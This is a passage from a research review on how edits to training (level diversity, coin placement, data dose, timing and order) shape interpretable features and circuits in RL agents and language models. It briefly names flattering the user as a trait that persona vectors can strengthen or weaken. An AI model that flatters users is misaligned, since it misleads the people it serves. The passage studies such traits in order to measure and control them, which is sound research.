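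For the last row, the researchers edited the game instead of the network, making buzzsaws invisible to measure how often an agent fails when it cannot see them. The weight edit raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 31.8 for invisible buzzsaws, so by this measure it made the agent about 39% blind to them. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Without the comparison to invisible buzzsaws, the rise in failures from 0.37% to 12.76% after the first edit might have looked like nearly complete blindness.

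### Training on more levels

The researchers found interpretable features mostly in the third layer, whose features represent objects. CoinRun also varies mainly in how its objects are arranged. Each level has a new layout, but the game uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular colour combinations, and the later ones responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to interpret.

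This led the researchers to the diversity hypothesis, a formation claim that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as objects, if its training environment varies enough at that level, and usually won't otherwise. Without diversity, a network can succeed by memorising, so training doesn't favour features that also work elsewhere. The researchers are more cautious about whether diversity is enough. It can't guarantee interpretable features, since a feature must also be useful for the task, but they expect it to be enough very often in practice.

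The match between layers and levels of abstraction is weaker evidence than it appears, because it depends partly on the architecture. The researchers had reduced the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, and found that this concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several.

To test the hypothesis, they trained new agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two runs for each set size. Two researchers then independently judged eight features from each network. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The last four columns of the table show the percentage of features that each researcher considered interpretable.

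| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (run 1, run 2) | Run 1, rater 1 | Run 1, rater 2 | Run 2, rater 1 | Run 2, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% |
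| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so even the agents trained on few levels had learned the game. Raters' scores for the same network differed by as much as 44 percentage points, but every rating for networks trained on 10,000 levels or more was higher than every rating for those trained on 3,000 or fewer.

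As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, the agents completed more unseen levels, but the average rating fell from 20% to 14%. The rating then rose to 85% at 30,000 levels. Most of that rise came after the agents could already complete 90% of unseen levels.

The blinding was incomplete. The raters did not see how many levels each agent was trained on, but they did see graphs of its value estimate, which could hint at the number. An agent trained on few levels can memorise how many time steps remain, and its estimate then rises smoothly towards the end of a level. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

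Another problem is that the scoring rule partly measured whether the network had memorised its levels, which makes a link between the ratings and the diversity of training levels less surprising. The features of an agent trained on 100 levels focused on background objects, probably because these helped to identify the level and how far the agent had got. A feature that raises the value estimate when it recognises a particular background object may be easy to understand, but it scored badly because the background should not matter in CoinRun.

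Hand-editing offers a more objective measure. Researchers could edit each of the 14 networks to remove its best candidate for a buzzsaw feature, then compare the increase in buzzsaw collisions with the increase when buzzsaws are invisible. The team edited only agents trained without a fixed set of levels, but it published the weights of the others, so this test would need no further training.

Adding levels also changes several things at once: there are more layouts and more combinations of layout and background, and the agent plays each level less often. An agent trained on 100 layouts with a new background at every attempt could not use the background to identify a level. If its features were as interpretable as those of agents trained on many levels, a greater variety of layouts would not be necessary for that interpretability.

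The researchers made a second training edit to try to improve their visualisations of what each part of the network responds to. They had produced these by starting from random noise and adjusting the picture until the part became highly active. This method often produces recognisable patterns for image classifiers, but for the CoinRun agent it gave only featureless clouds of colour. To test whether the cause was a lack of variety in the pictures, they retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, and also tried adding noise to the pictures. Neither change improved the visualisations.

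"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that the agent could still rely on simple shortcuts, such as recognising an object from a few pixels, because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. On this view, diversity matters only if the task forces the network to cope with it. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever added diversity fails to produce interpretable features, the explanation could be that the task did not require enough visual ability. A better test would specify beforehand which visual distinctions the new graphics force the agent to make, and then check whether features for them appear.

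### Moving the coin

The 2020 agent developed a coin feature even though the coin was always at the end of its training levels, so the coin's position doesn't have to vary for such a feature to form. But a network can detect coins without using them to decide where to move. It may instead pursue a proxy goal, one that earned reward during training because it coincided with the intended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines agents that trained with the coin always at the end of the level and tended to run past it when it was elsewhere. The researchers compared the agents' value estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than earlier, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Saliency maps for the value estimate highlighted the wall at the end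 at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers caution that the coin may still have mattered somewhat, and that they looked only at the strength of each pixel's effect because its sign was hard to interpret.

This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which the agent's value estimate rose when it mistook a background shape for a coin. The two agents had different architectures, and the 2020 agent trained for about ten times as long. The 2020 team also points out that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, so a network can divide their effect on the value estimate in many ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions fit the training levels equally well, so different training runs may well arrive at different ones.

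Editing the finished game also revealed a difference between the policy and the value function of a single network. "Move right" and "move to the wall" lead to the same behaviour as long as the wall is solid, so the researchers made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, but the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to predict reward at the wall, although both used the same convolutional layers. A saliency map of the value function would therefore have been misleading about the policy.

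The researchers then placed the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels, which made the resulting agents run past it far less often.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a related edit in which the coin's position varied in every training level, but only within a limited range. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level, measured from left to right, later collected coins placed anywhere in it. The results are averages over ten seeds. These agents used a different learning algorithm and had a memory, so the finding doesn't depend on one set-up.

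An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it, so both papers made the coin invisible to get a baseline for how often an agent with the same skills reaches it by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent trained with fixed coins earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. In the earlier paper, such agents missed the coin slightly less often than the baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

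Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their *CoinRun* agent with a simple program that alternated between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and the program in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference may just reflect the agent's greater skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles. Making the coin invisible is a better control because it leaves that skill unchanged.

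Researchers can also change which situations an agent encounters by changing the length of its training games. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The first 25 steps almost always include monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games even after it had destroyed all the monsters, and got fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step games did not do this, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

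All these edits changed the agents' behaviour as one would expect if they had altered the agents' goals, but neither paper reports measuring the retrained networks' internals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives value estimates and saliency maps only for agents trained with the coin at the end, and doesn't say whether a visible coin raised the value estimate in the agents trained with 2% of coins moved.

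At least two internal changes could explain the improvement. The retrained network might have formed a coin feature that the original lacked, or both networks might have had the feature but used it differently. The coin feature in the 2020 agent makes the second explanation plausible. Researchers could test this by looking for coin features in agents from both kinds of training and removing them with the same weight edit. If both networks have the feature but removing it makes only the retrained agent run past coins, the training edit changed how the network uses the feature, not whether it forms. Repeating the permeable-wall test on the retrained agents would also show whether they still move right after passing the coin's usual position.

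### Moving the cheese

In another game from the same paper, a mouse looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions reached cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but they still used the corner as a proxy goal unless the region was quite large.

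This seems to be a much weaker response than the one to moving the coin in 2% of levels, even though the edit was much larger. The moved coins could be anywhere in the level, so some training levels directly penalised an agent that always ran to the end. With the cheese in a small corner region, an agent could always succeed by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese when it arrived. The range of positions may therefore matter more than the share of levels changed. Still, coins confined to the last fifth of a level were enough for CoinRun agents, so range alone doesn't explain the difference either. Training a maze agent with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze in 2% of levels would allow a more direct comparison.

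Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. They trained no networks themselves. They first examined the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese branched off from the path to the corner. The agent went for the cheese in 71.4% of them, and a simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after accounting for path length, although only the path should matter for reaching the cheese quickly.

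A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at the activity, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that seemed to track the position of the cheese. They tested this with a form of activation patching, replacing these channels' activity with activity from a different maze. If the channels represent only where the cheese is, the patch should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the patch changed the agent's most likely move at the branching point in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was not.

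A control with 11 other channels, chosen at random, makes the result look more modest. The table shows how much the patch changed the probabilities of the agent's moves, averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that seem to track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the first group was more disruptive when the cheese was elsewhere, as the claim predicts. But more than two thirds of that group's effect occurred when the cheese was in the same place, so these channels also carry other information that affects the agent's moves. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only cheese.

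The researchers could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the path to a target. In 13×13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The agent was also harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner.

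These experiments support the claim that the channels help guide the agent to the cheese at runtime. They don't show that the channels formed because the cheese varied in position during training. Comparing agents trained with different region sizes could test this, and those agents already exist, but Mini and colleagues searched for cheese-tracking channels only in the agent trained on the 5×5 region. For 13 of the agents, with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, they repeated only the statistical analysis of behaviour. All 13 were less likely to go for the cheese when it was further from the corner. The agents trained with the two smallest regions never went for cheese outside the top right 5×5 squares.

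The agent trained with the cheese always in the same square would be the most informative to examine. If it also has channels that track the cheese wherever it appears, then varying the cheese's position during training was not necessary for those channels to form, and the agents must differ in how later layers use them. If it doesn't, the formation claim gains only a little support, because there is just one agent for each region size and the difference might be due to the seed.

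### Agents that plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The agent had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves, but it solved more puzzles when it had to wait a few time steps before its first move. This suggested it was using the extra time to plan.

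Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes given only the picture of the board. The predictions from the network's activity formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved while the agent waited, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that looked promising but would not have worked.

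To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short solution and a longer one. They then added the directions found by the probes to the network's activity so that it represented the longer route. When they did this in the third and last recurrent layer, the agent walked the longer route in 98.8% of puzzles and pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in only 27.8% and 4.1% of puzzles, respectively.

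They also examined a checkpoint after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes decoded the plans at a checkpoint, the more the agent benefited from extra time to think. This is evidence about when planning develops, but they observed training without editing it, so they can't tell which property of Sokoban causes that development. They leave the role of the environment's rules to future work.

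Sokoban agents may learn to plan because mistakes in the game are often permanent. To test this, researchers could train a second agent in a version where the player can also pull boxes, and so undo a bad push, then compare how well probes can decode each agent's plans and how often interventions on those plans succeed. Pulling would also make the puzzles easier, so a sham edit should make the original game equally easy in another way, such as using fewer boxes, while keeping mistakes permanent.

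### Changing the learning algorithm

The same environment can produce different internal structures under different algorithms. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained agents in a symmetrical labyrinth where reaching the goal takes six choices between two paths. They compared DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, with PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly and learns a value function to help with this. The two networks had the same architecture up to their final layers, and both solved the labyrinth.

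Halvagal and colleagues compared the networks' activity at different places in the labyrinth. In the DQN network, places that occupied equivalent positions in the labyrinth's structure produced similar activity, even if they required different moves. In the PPO network, places that required the same move produced similar activity.

The algorithms also differ in how they collect data. DQN reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from its latest actions. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with an algorithm that estimates future reward, like DQN, but learns only from its latest actions, like PPO. Its network resembled the DQN network, so the difference between the DQN and PPO networks probably comes from what the algorithms optimise rather than how they collect data.

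This experiment changed the algorithm but not the labyrinth, so it doesn't directly test how the structure of the task shapes the network. Researchers could test this by blocking some of the labyrinth's paths, so that places that were equivalent no longer are, and then retraining. The similarity between the representations of those places should disappear in the DQN network but mostly remain in the PPO network wherever the best move stays the same.

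The result also limits the conclusions from the CoinRun and cheese experiments, which all used PPO or another algorithm that trains the policy directly. Such agents may be especially likely to organise their internal activity by the next move. In CoinRun with the coin at the end, that move is usually to the right whether or not a coin is visible. An agent trained with DQN on the same levels might represent the coin differently, even if it also runs past the coin.

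## Varying the amount, timing and order of a training edit

Comparing networks trained with and without an edit can show that the edit had an effect, but many causes could push a measurement in the expected direction. A formation claim is easier to refute if it also predicts how the effect depends on the size of the edit or on when in training researchers make it.

### Doses and responses

The dose is the size of a training edit, such as the share of examples changed or the number of distinct levels. To study its effect, researchers train networks at several doses and plot an internal measure, such as the prefix-matching score, against the dose. They also need networks with a dose of zero, which go through the same procedure with nothing changed. Ideally, they would also include a sham edit of the same size for each dose, because larger edits tend to have larger side effects.

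The response can be linear, with equal increases in the dose having equal effects, or saturating, with each increase having less effect than the last. There may also be a threshold below which nothing happens. The response can even reverse direction, as when raters found CoinRun features less interpretable as the number of training levels rose to 1,000 and more interpretable after that. Testing only two doses can't distinguish these shapes. If a score is 0.1 with no repeated text and 0.9 with 10% repeated text, it might have risen steadily, jumped at 1% or peaked at 5%.

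Different measures of the same circuit can also respond differently. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* describes models trained on text in which a varying share of passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. At the lowest share, 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads develop faster and become stronger, but had no significant effect on when they started to form. That depended on the batch size B and the context length C, and the number of updates before the heads appeared was roughly

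e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates. The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the starting point is weak, though, because the correlation was −0.64, which is far from zero, and there was only one run for each share. Wang and Murfet varied the weight of repeated tokens from 0 to 4 and found that the heads formed sooner at higher weights.

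Testing more doses doesn't help if a confound grows along with the dose. As Li and colleagues added more 4chan text, their models got steadily better at detecting toxic text. But the total amount of training text also grew steadily, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which could have produced much the same curve. A confound is less likely to explain a sudden change at a dose that a theory predicted in advance.

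### A critical amount of data

Sometimes a network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets those right too. This is called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises.

Their main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 such sums. A network can memorise the sums in its training data, or it can use a method that Nanda and colleagues had worked out by examining trained networks. The network treats numbers as angles and scores each possible answer c by adding up

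cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. Every cosine is 1 if c is correct, and some are very likely to be much lower if it isn't.

The networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such circuits more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store every added example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of a generalising circuit should stay the same because it already handles the new examples. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient. Above that size, training eventually favours the generalising circuit, but the improvement comes late because this circuit develops more slowly.

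From this theory they derived four predictions.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With more data, memorising needs larger weights for the same logits, but generalising doesn't | Confirmed, with much variation between seeds |
| A network that has grokked will lose the ability if it trains further on too small a part of the data, with a sharp change near the critical size | Confirmed |
| The strength of weight decay doesn't affect how much the network loses | Confirmed for addition and for most of the other tasks tried |
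| Near the critical size, a network may end up generalising only partly | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs |

The most surprising prediction is that the strength of weight decay shouldn't move the threshold, even though weight decay drives the whole process in this theory. This is because the threshold depends only on which circuit is more efficient. The last prediction, partial generalisation, was weaker because the theory also allowed one circuit to dominate completely. To find partial generalisation, Varma and colleagues trained models with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050.

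They also measured the circuits themselves by splitting each network's logits into the part that fits the cosine formula and the rest. The ratio of the two parts rose steadily as the dataset grew, by a factor of about a million in total. This measure probably overstates the generalising circuit, because memorised answers also partly fit the formula.

The threshold is less definite than it is in theory. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy on new sums with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked the full dataset kept about the same accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplification. They also acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete.

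Later work has extended these experiments to other questions about dose. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) reports that networks generalise fastest at an intermediate dataset size, rather than continuing to speed up as the dataset grows beyond the minimum they need. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits formulas for how long networks take to memorise and to generalise, using tasks like the one above with primes up to 139 in place of 113. Extrapolated to larger primes, the formulas predict that no model of any size will grok consistently above about 168.

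### A threshold in the variety of tasks

The dose can also be the number of different tasks in the training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks that are each defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gives examples of an input x and an output y, where y is the dot product of w and x plus noise, and the model has to predict the output for a new input.

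A model can memorize the training problems and work out which one the prompt comes from, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples and works for problems the model has never seen. The researchers compared the model's answers with what each method would predict. Models trained on few problems behaved as if they had memorized them, and models trained on many behaved more like ridge regression.

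Every model in this comparison trained on 128 million sequences, so each problem appeared about 125,000 times when there were 1,024 problems, but only about 3,900 times when there were 32,768. The models might have stopped memorizing problems simply because each one appeared less often, so Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with two and four times as many sequences. Between 1,024 and 16,384 problems, the extra training moved the models away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved them closer, even though memorizing the problems would have given a lower training loss, so too little repetition can't explain the result.

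They didn't predict this threshold, and write that it violated the reasonable expectation that more training on the same problems would favour remembering at every dose. They then found that the threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the length of w, and that stronger weight decay lowered it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorising to generalising in several other set-ups. But the regression study compared only the models' predictions, so it doesn't show which circuits changed.

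In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied the number of Markov chains used to generate the training data and examined the models' internal mechanisms. In a Markov chain, the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. A two-layer transformer could either identify the chain and recall its probabilities or use an induction head to estimate them from the sequence.

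The induction head formed when there were more than about 94 chains. Almost every run produced either a strong head or none. When the researchers trained 64 seeds with exactly 94 chains, some formed the head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

They explain the threshold by proposing that whichever circuit becomes useful first holds back the other. If so, slowing the induction head's development or making memorisation easier should raise the threshold. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead gave a later layer the identity of the chain each sequence came from, it rose about tenfold. The theory had predicted that both changes would raise the threshold, but not by how much.

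The threshold also depends on how long the model has trained when researchers measure it. With somewhat more than 94 chains, the induction head forms but later gives way to memorising if training continues. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the head lasts indefinitely only above about 7,000 chains, so researchers who use very long training runs could find a threshold of about 7,000 instead of 94.

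Gibson and colleagues also tested their theory with a training edit. In these chains, the second-to-last state is slightly more likely than average to come next. This gives the network a small reason to attend to the previous state, which helps the induction head start forming. They removed this pattern by replacing the second-to-last state with a random draw. According to the theory, the network's tendency to match states should still grow in proportion to the training time t. Attention to the previous state should now grow only because matching does, at a rate proportional to t, so its total should be proportional to t² instead of t. Both predictions held in a simplified transformer with only a few parameters, and predicting the exponent of a growth curve is a stricter test than predicting only its direction.

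### How often a verb appears

Finer doses are possible with natural text. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, studied how BERT chooses between forms such as "adds" and "add". They compared three hypotheses:

- BERT applies a perfect rule, so word frequency shouldn't matter.
- BERT only remembers which words occur together, so it should fail on pairs of subject and verb that it has never seen.
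- BERT applies the rule but sometimes misjudges whether a word is singular or plural. Its mistakes should then match those misjudgements.

They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from the training text, then put some back so that each form of each verb appeared a fixed number of times. They tested nine doses, from 1 to 10,000. This changed the size of the training text by less than 1%, and the models at the two extremes were almost equally good at filling in hidden words in general (59.91% and 59.96%). A change in overall training is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the models.

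The error rate fell steadily as verbs became more frequent. Probes also became better at classifying verbs as singular or plural from BERT's activity, and their errors roughly accounted for BERT's own, as the third hypothesis predicts. The probes needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to work well.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the frequency of one form constant and varied that of the other. If "add" was much more common than "adds", BERT tended to choose "add" even where it was wrong. But the probes recognised the rarer form just as well as before, so the third hypothesis doesn't explain these mistakes. Frequent words are usually also more frequent than their alternatives, so both experiments are needed to separate the effects of absolute and relative frequency.

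Wei and colleagues had already seen both frequency effects as correlations in ordinary training text, so the direction of the error curves wasn't a new prediction. Comparing BERT's errors with the probes' errors did test the hypothesis, which passed in one experiment and failed in the other. They trained one model for each dose. The curves look smooth with 60 verbs, but all the verbs in a model share its seed.

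### How many runs each dose needs

The number of runs depends on how large the expected difference is compared with the variation between seeds. Let d be the difference between the averages at two doses, divided by the standard deviation between seeds. The number of runs per dose is then approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 16 runs per dose if d is 1, and about 63 if d is 0.5.

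If each run either learns a solution or doesn't, the relevant quantities are the shares of successful runs, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% requires about 90 runs per dose (7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04). Few experiments have nearly that many. Wang and Murfet's 100 networks per dataset of brackets would be enough, but the grokking experiment had only ten seeds per dataset size.

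Testing intermediate doses also requires more runs. Suppose the response is linear and outcomes at the highest and lowest doses differ by one standard deviation. Testing only those two doses takes about 32 runs in total, while fitting a line through five evenly spaced doses takes about 65. The additional runs are worthwhile only if the shape of the response matters, as it does when a theory predicts a threshold.

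Researchers can study thresholds more efficiently by training the same seed at many doses and recording the dose at which its behaviour changes, as Gibson and colleagues did with 16 seeds. Each seed then gives a number instead of a yes or no. If an intervention shifts the threshold by one standard deviation, 16 seeds per condition are enough to detect the shift, although each seed requires several runs.

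### Damage early in training

The same edit can have different effects at different points in training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, based their experiment on the finding that animals' sight can suffer permanently if they can't see properly early in life. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures that were blurred at first, by shrinking them from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels and enlarging them again. The network then trained for another 160 epochs on sharp pictures, however long the blur had lasted.

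If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst case it made about three times as many errors as normal. To test timing separately from duration, the researchers also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs starting at different times. Blur that started around epoch 30 did the most damage, and blur that started late did little or none.

Other edits served much the same purpose as sham edits. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the class labels for the same period also changed every example, but the network recovered once the change ended. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the pictures. The researchers suggest that the network learns from blurred pictures that there are no fine details to find, but learns nothing about pictures from noise.

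They also measured the Fisher information, which is how much the output changed when they slightly changed each layer's weights. Normally the middle layers mattered most. After 100 epochs of blur, the network relied mainly on its upper layers, even after the pictures became sharp. Removing the blur earlier let the middle layers partly recover. Turning the pictures upside down instead of blurring them didn't cause this shift to the upper layers.

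The decline in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, could have produced the same result. The rate fell by 3% every epoch, so after 100 epochs it was about 5% of its starting value. A network that first saw sharp pictures at that point had to learn from them in much smaller steps. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. The damage took longer to become permanent, but the pattern was similar.

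The effect of timing is harder to isolate when an edit continues until the end of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes language models that began training on safety data at different points. Starting at the beginning made it somewhat easier to distinguish safe from unsafe text using the models' activations, while starting 20% to 60% of the way through often made the models' behaviour more robust. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the experiment varied amount and timing together. Giving each model the same amount of safety data in a block of fixed length, starting at different points, would isolate the effect of timing.

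### The same data in a different order

To study order alone, researchers have to give every network the same examples. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) distinguishes the order of examples from the choice of examples, since many curricula change both. Suppose one network trains on text A and then text B, and another trains on B and then A. At the end, both have seen the same text, so any systematic difference between them comes from the order. Halfway through, one has seen only A and the other only B, so a comparison then tests the effect of content.

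Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, measured part of the induction circuit in such an experiment. They used the influence scores from *Mechanistic Data Attribution* to select 1.2 billion tokens of text that should help the circuit form. They then trained two models with about 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one with the selected text first and the other with all the text in the ordinary order.

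Attention to the previous token developed in both models. The ability to match the current token with its earlier occurrence developed sooner in the model that started with the selected text, but this lead had disappeared by the end of training. The two models had read different text at the time of the lead, so the lead is evidence about the text's content as much as its order. The model that started with the selected text kept its advantage in prediction. It reached the other model's final performance after 82 billion tokens and finished with a perplexity of 12.50, against 12.56 for the other (perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better).

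An experiment on a smaller model varied the order within the selected text. One part of that text should help with both attention to the previous token and matching, and the other mainly with matching. The table shows the perplexity after training on the same text in each of the three orders.

| Order of the selected text | All text | Computer code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills, then matching | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
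| Mixed | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Matching, then both skills | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

The first order was best overall but worst on web text. All these differences are below 1%, and each order had only one run.

The researchers also varied how much of the selected text came first, again with one run per amount. After 3 billion tokens of training, perplexity was 25.92 with none of it first, 25.68 with 1.2 billion tokens (a 0.9% improvement) and 25.78 with 2 billion (0.6%). The apparent peak at 1.2 billion could be chance. In three other pairs of runs with different starting weights, the curriculum's improvement over ordinary training ranged from 1.0% to 1.6%, a wider spread than the difference between the two amounts.

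Sorting training data by one property can unintentionally sort it by another. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on the same text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. The models all went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in them. However, easy and hard texts tend to come from different sources, so sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source. Sorting by difficulty within each source and keeping the mix of sources constant throughout training would avoid this.

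### Recency and the learning rate

Even when every run uses the same examples, a network may remember the text it sees last better than the rest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compares learning rate schedules by testing finished models on their own training text. Models fitted the last part of the text especially closely if the learning rate had stayed constant or fallen only to a tenth of its peak. If it had fallen steadily to zero, they fitted text from slightly before the end best, because the final updates were too small to have much effect.

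*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of test to decide where to put data. The researchers inserted the same high-quality text into a different tenth of training in each run. The text helped most when inserted at the point in training whose data a finished model had the lowest loss on. With a learning rate that drops in steps, this point can come well before the end of training.

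The learning rate schedule can reverse the effect of an edit. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that raising the share of carefully chosen text in the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores when the learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then fell during that last 10%. Under a cosine schedule, where the rate falls gradually and was already low by then, the same edit made the scores slightly worse. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) argues for planning the data and the learning rate together.

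An experiment on order should therefore test each order under at least two learning-rate schedules. If one order produces a stronger circuit under only one schedule, the order alone isn't the cause. Researchers can also finish every run with the same long stretch of shuffled text, as in the experiment with 100 billion tokens, where shuffled text followed the selected text. This reduces recency effects but may also erase the difference they are studying, so they need to measure the circuit at several checkpoints.

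Recency can also affect internal measures directly. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's activations linearly encode how recently it learned something. A probe trained to distinguish two kinds of text might therefore succeed only because the model learned one of them later. Reversing the training order in half of the runs and testing a single probe on both halves would reveal this.

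## Edits to the fine-tuning of large language models

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, often a few thousand examples. Researchers can therefore repeat it many times with different data, even on models that would cost too much to pretrain again. They can edit the examples, the prompts that accompany them, or the environment and rewards in a reinforcement-learning run.

### Predicting a trait from the data

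In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's residual stream that represent character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is the average activity in responses with the trait minus the average in responses without it. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activity while the model runs should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Researchers call this steering, and it tests a claim about the model's behavior at runtime.

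Researchers can also use the same vector to predict how training data will affect the trait. Suppose the model's activity on one dataset's answers lies, on average, 2 units further along the vector than its activity on its own answers to the same questions, while for a second dataset the difference is 0.5. Fine-tuning on the first dataset should then strengthen the trait more, which researchers can check by fine-tuning a copy of the model on each. Even if such predictions held for many datasets, differences in length or accuracy might explain the results, because flattering answers may also be longer or less accurate. Datasets that match in length and accuracy but differ along the vector would make a better test.

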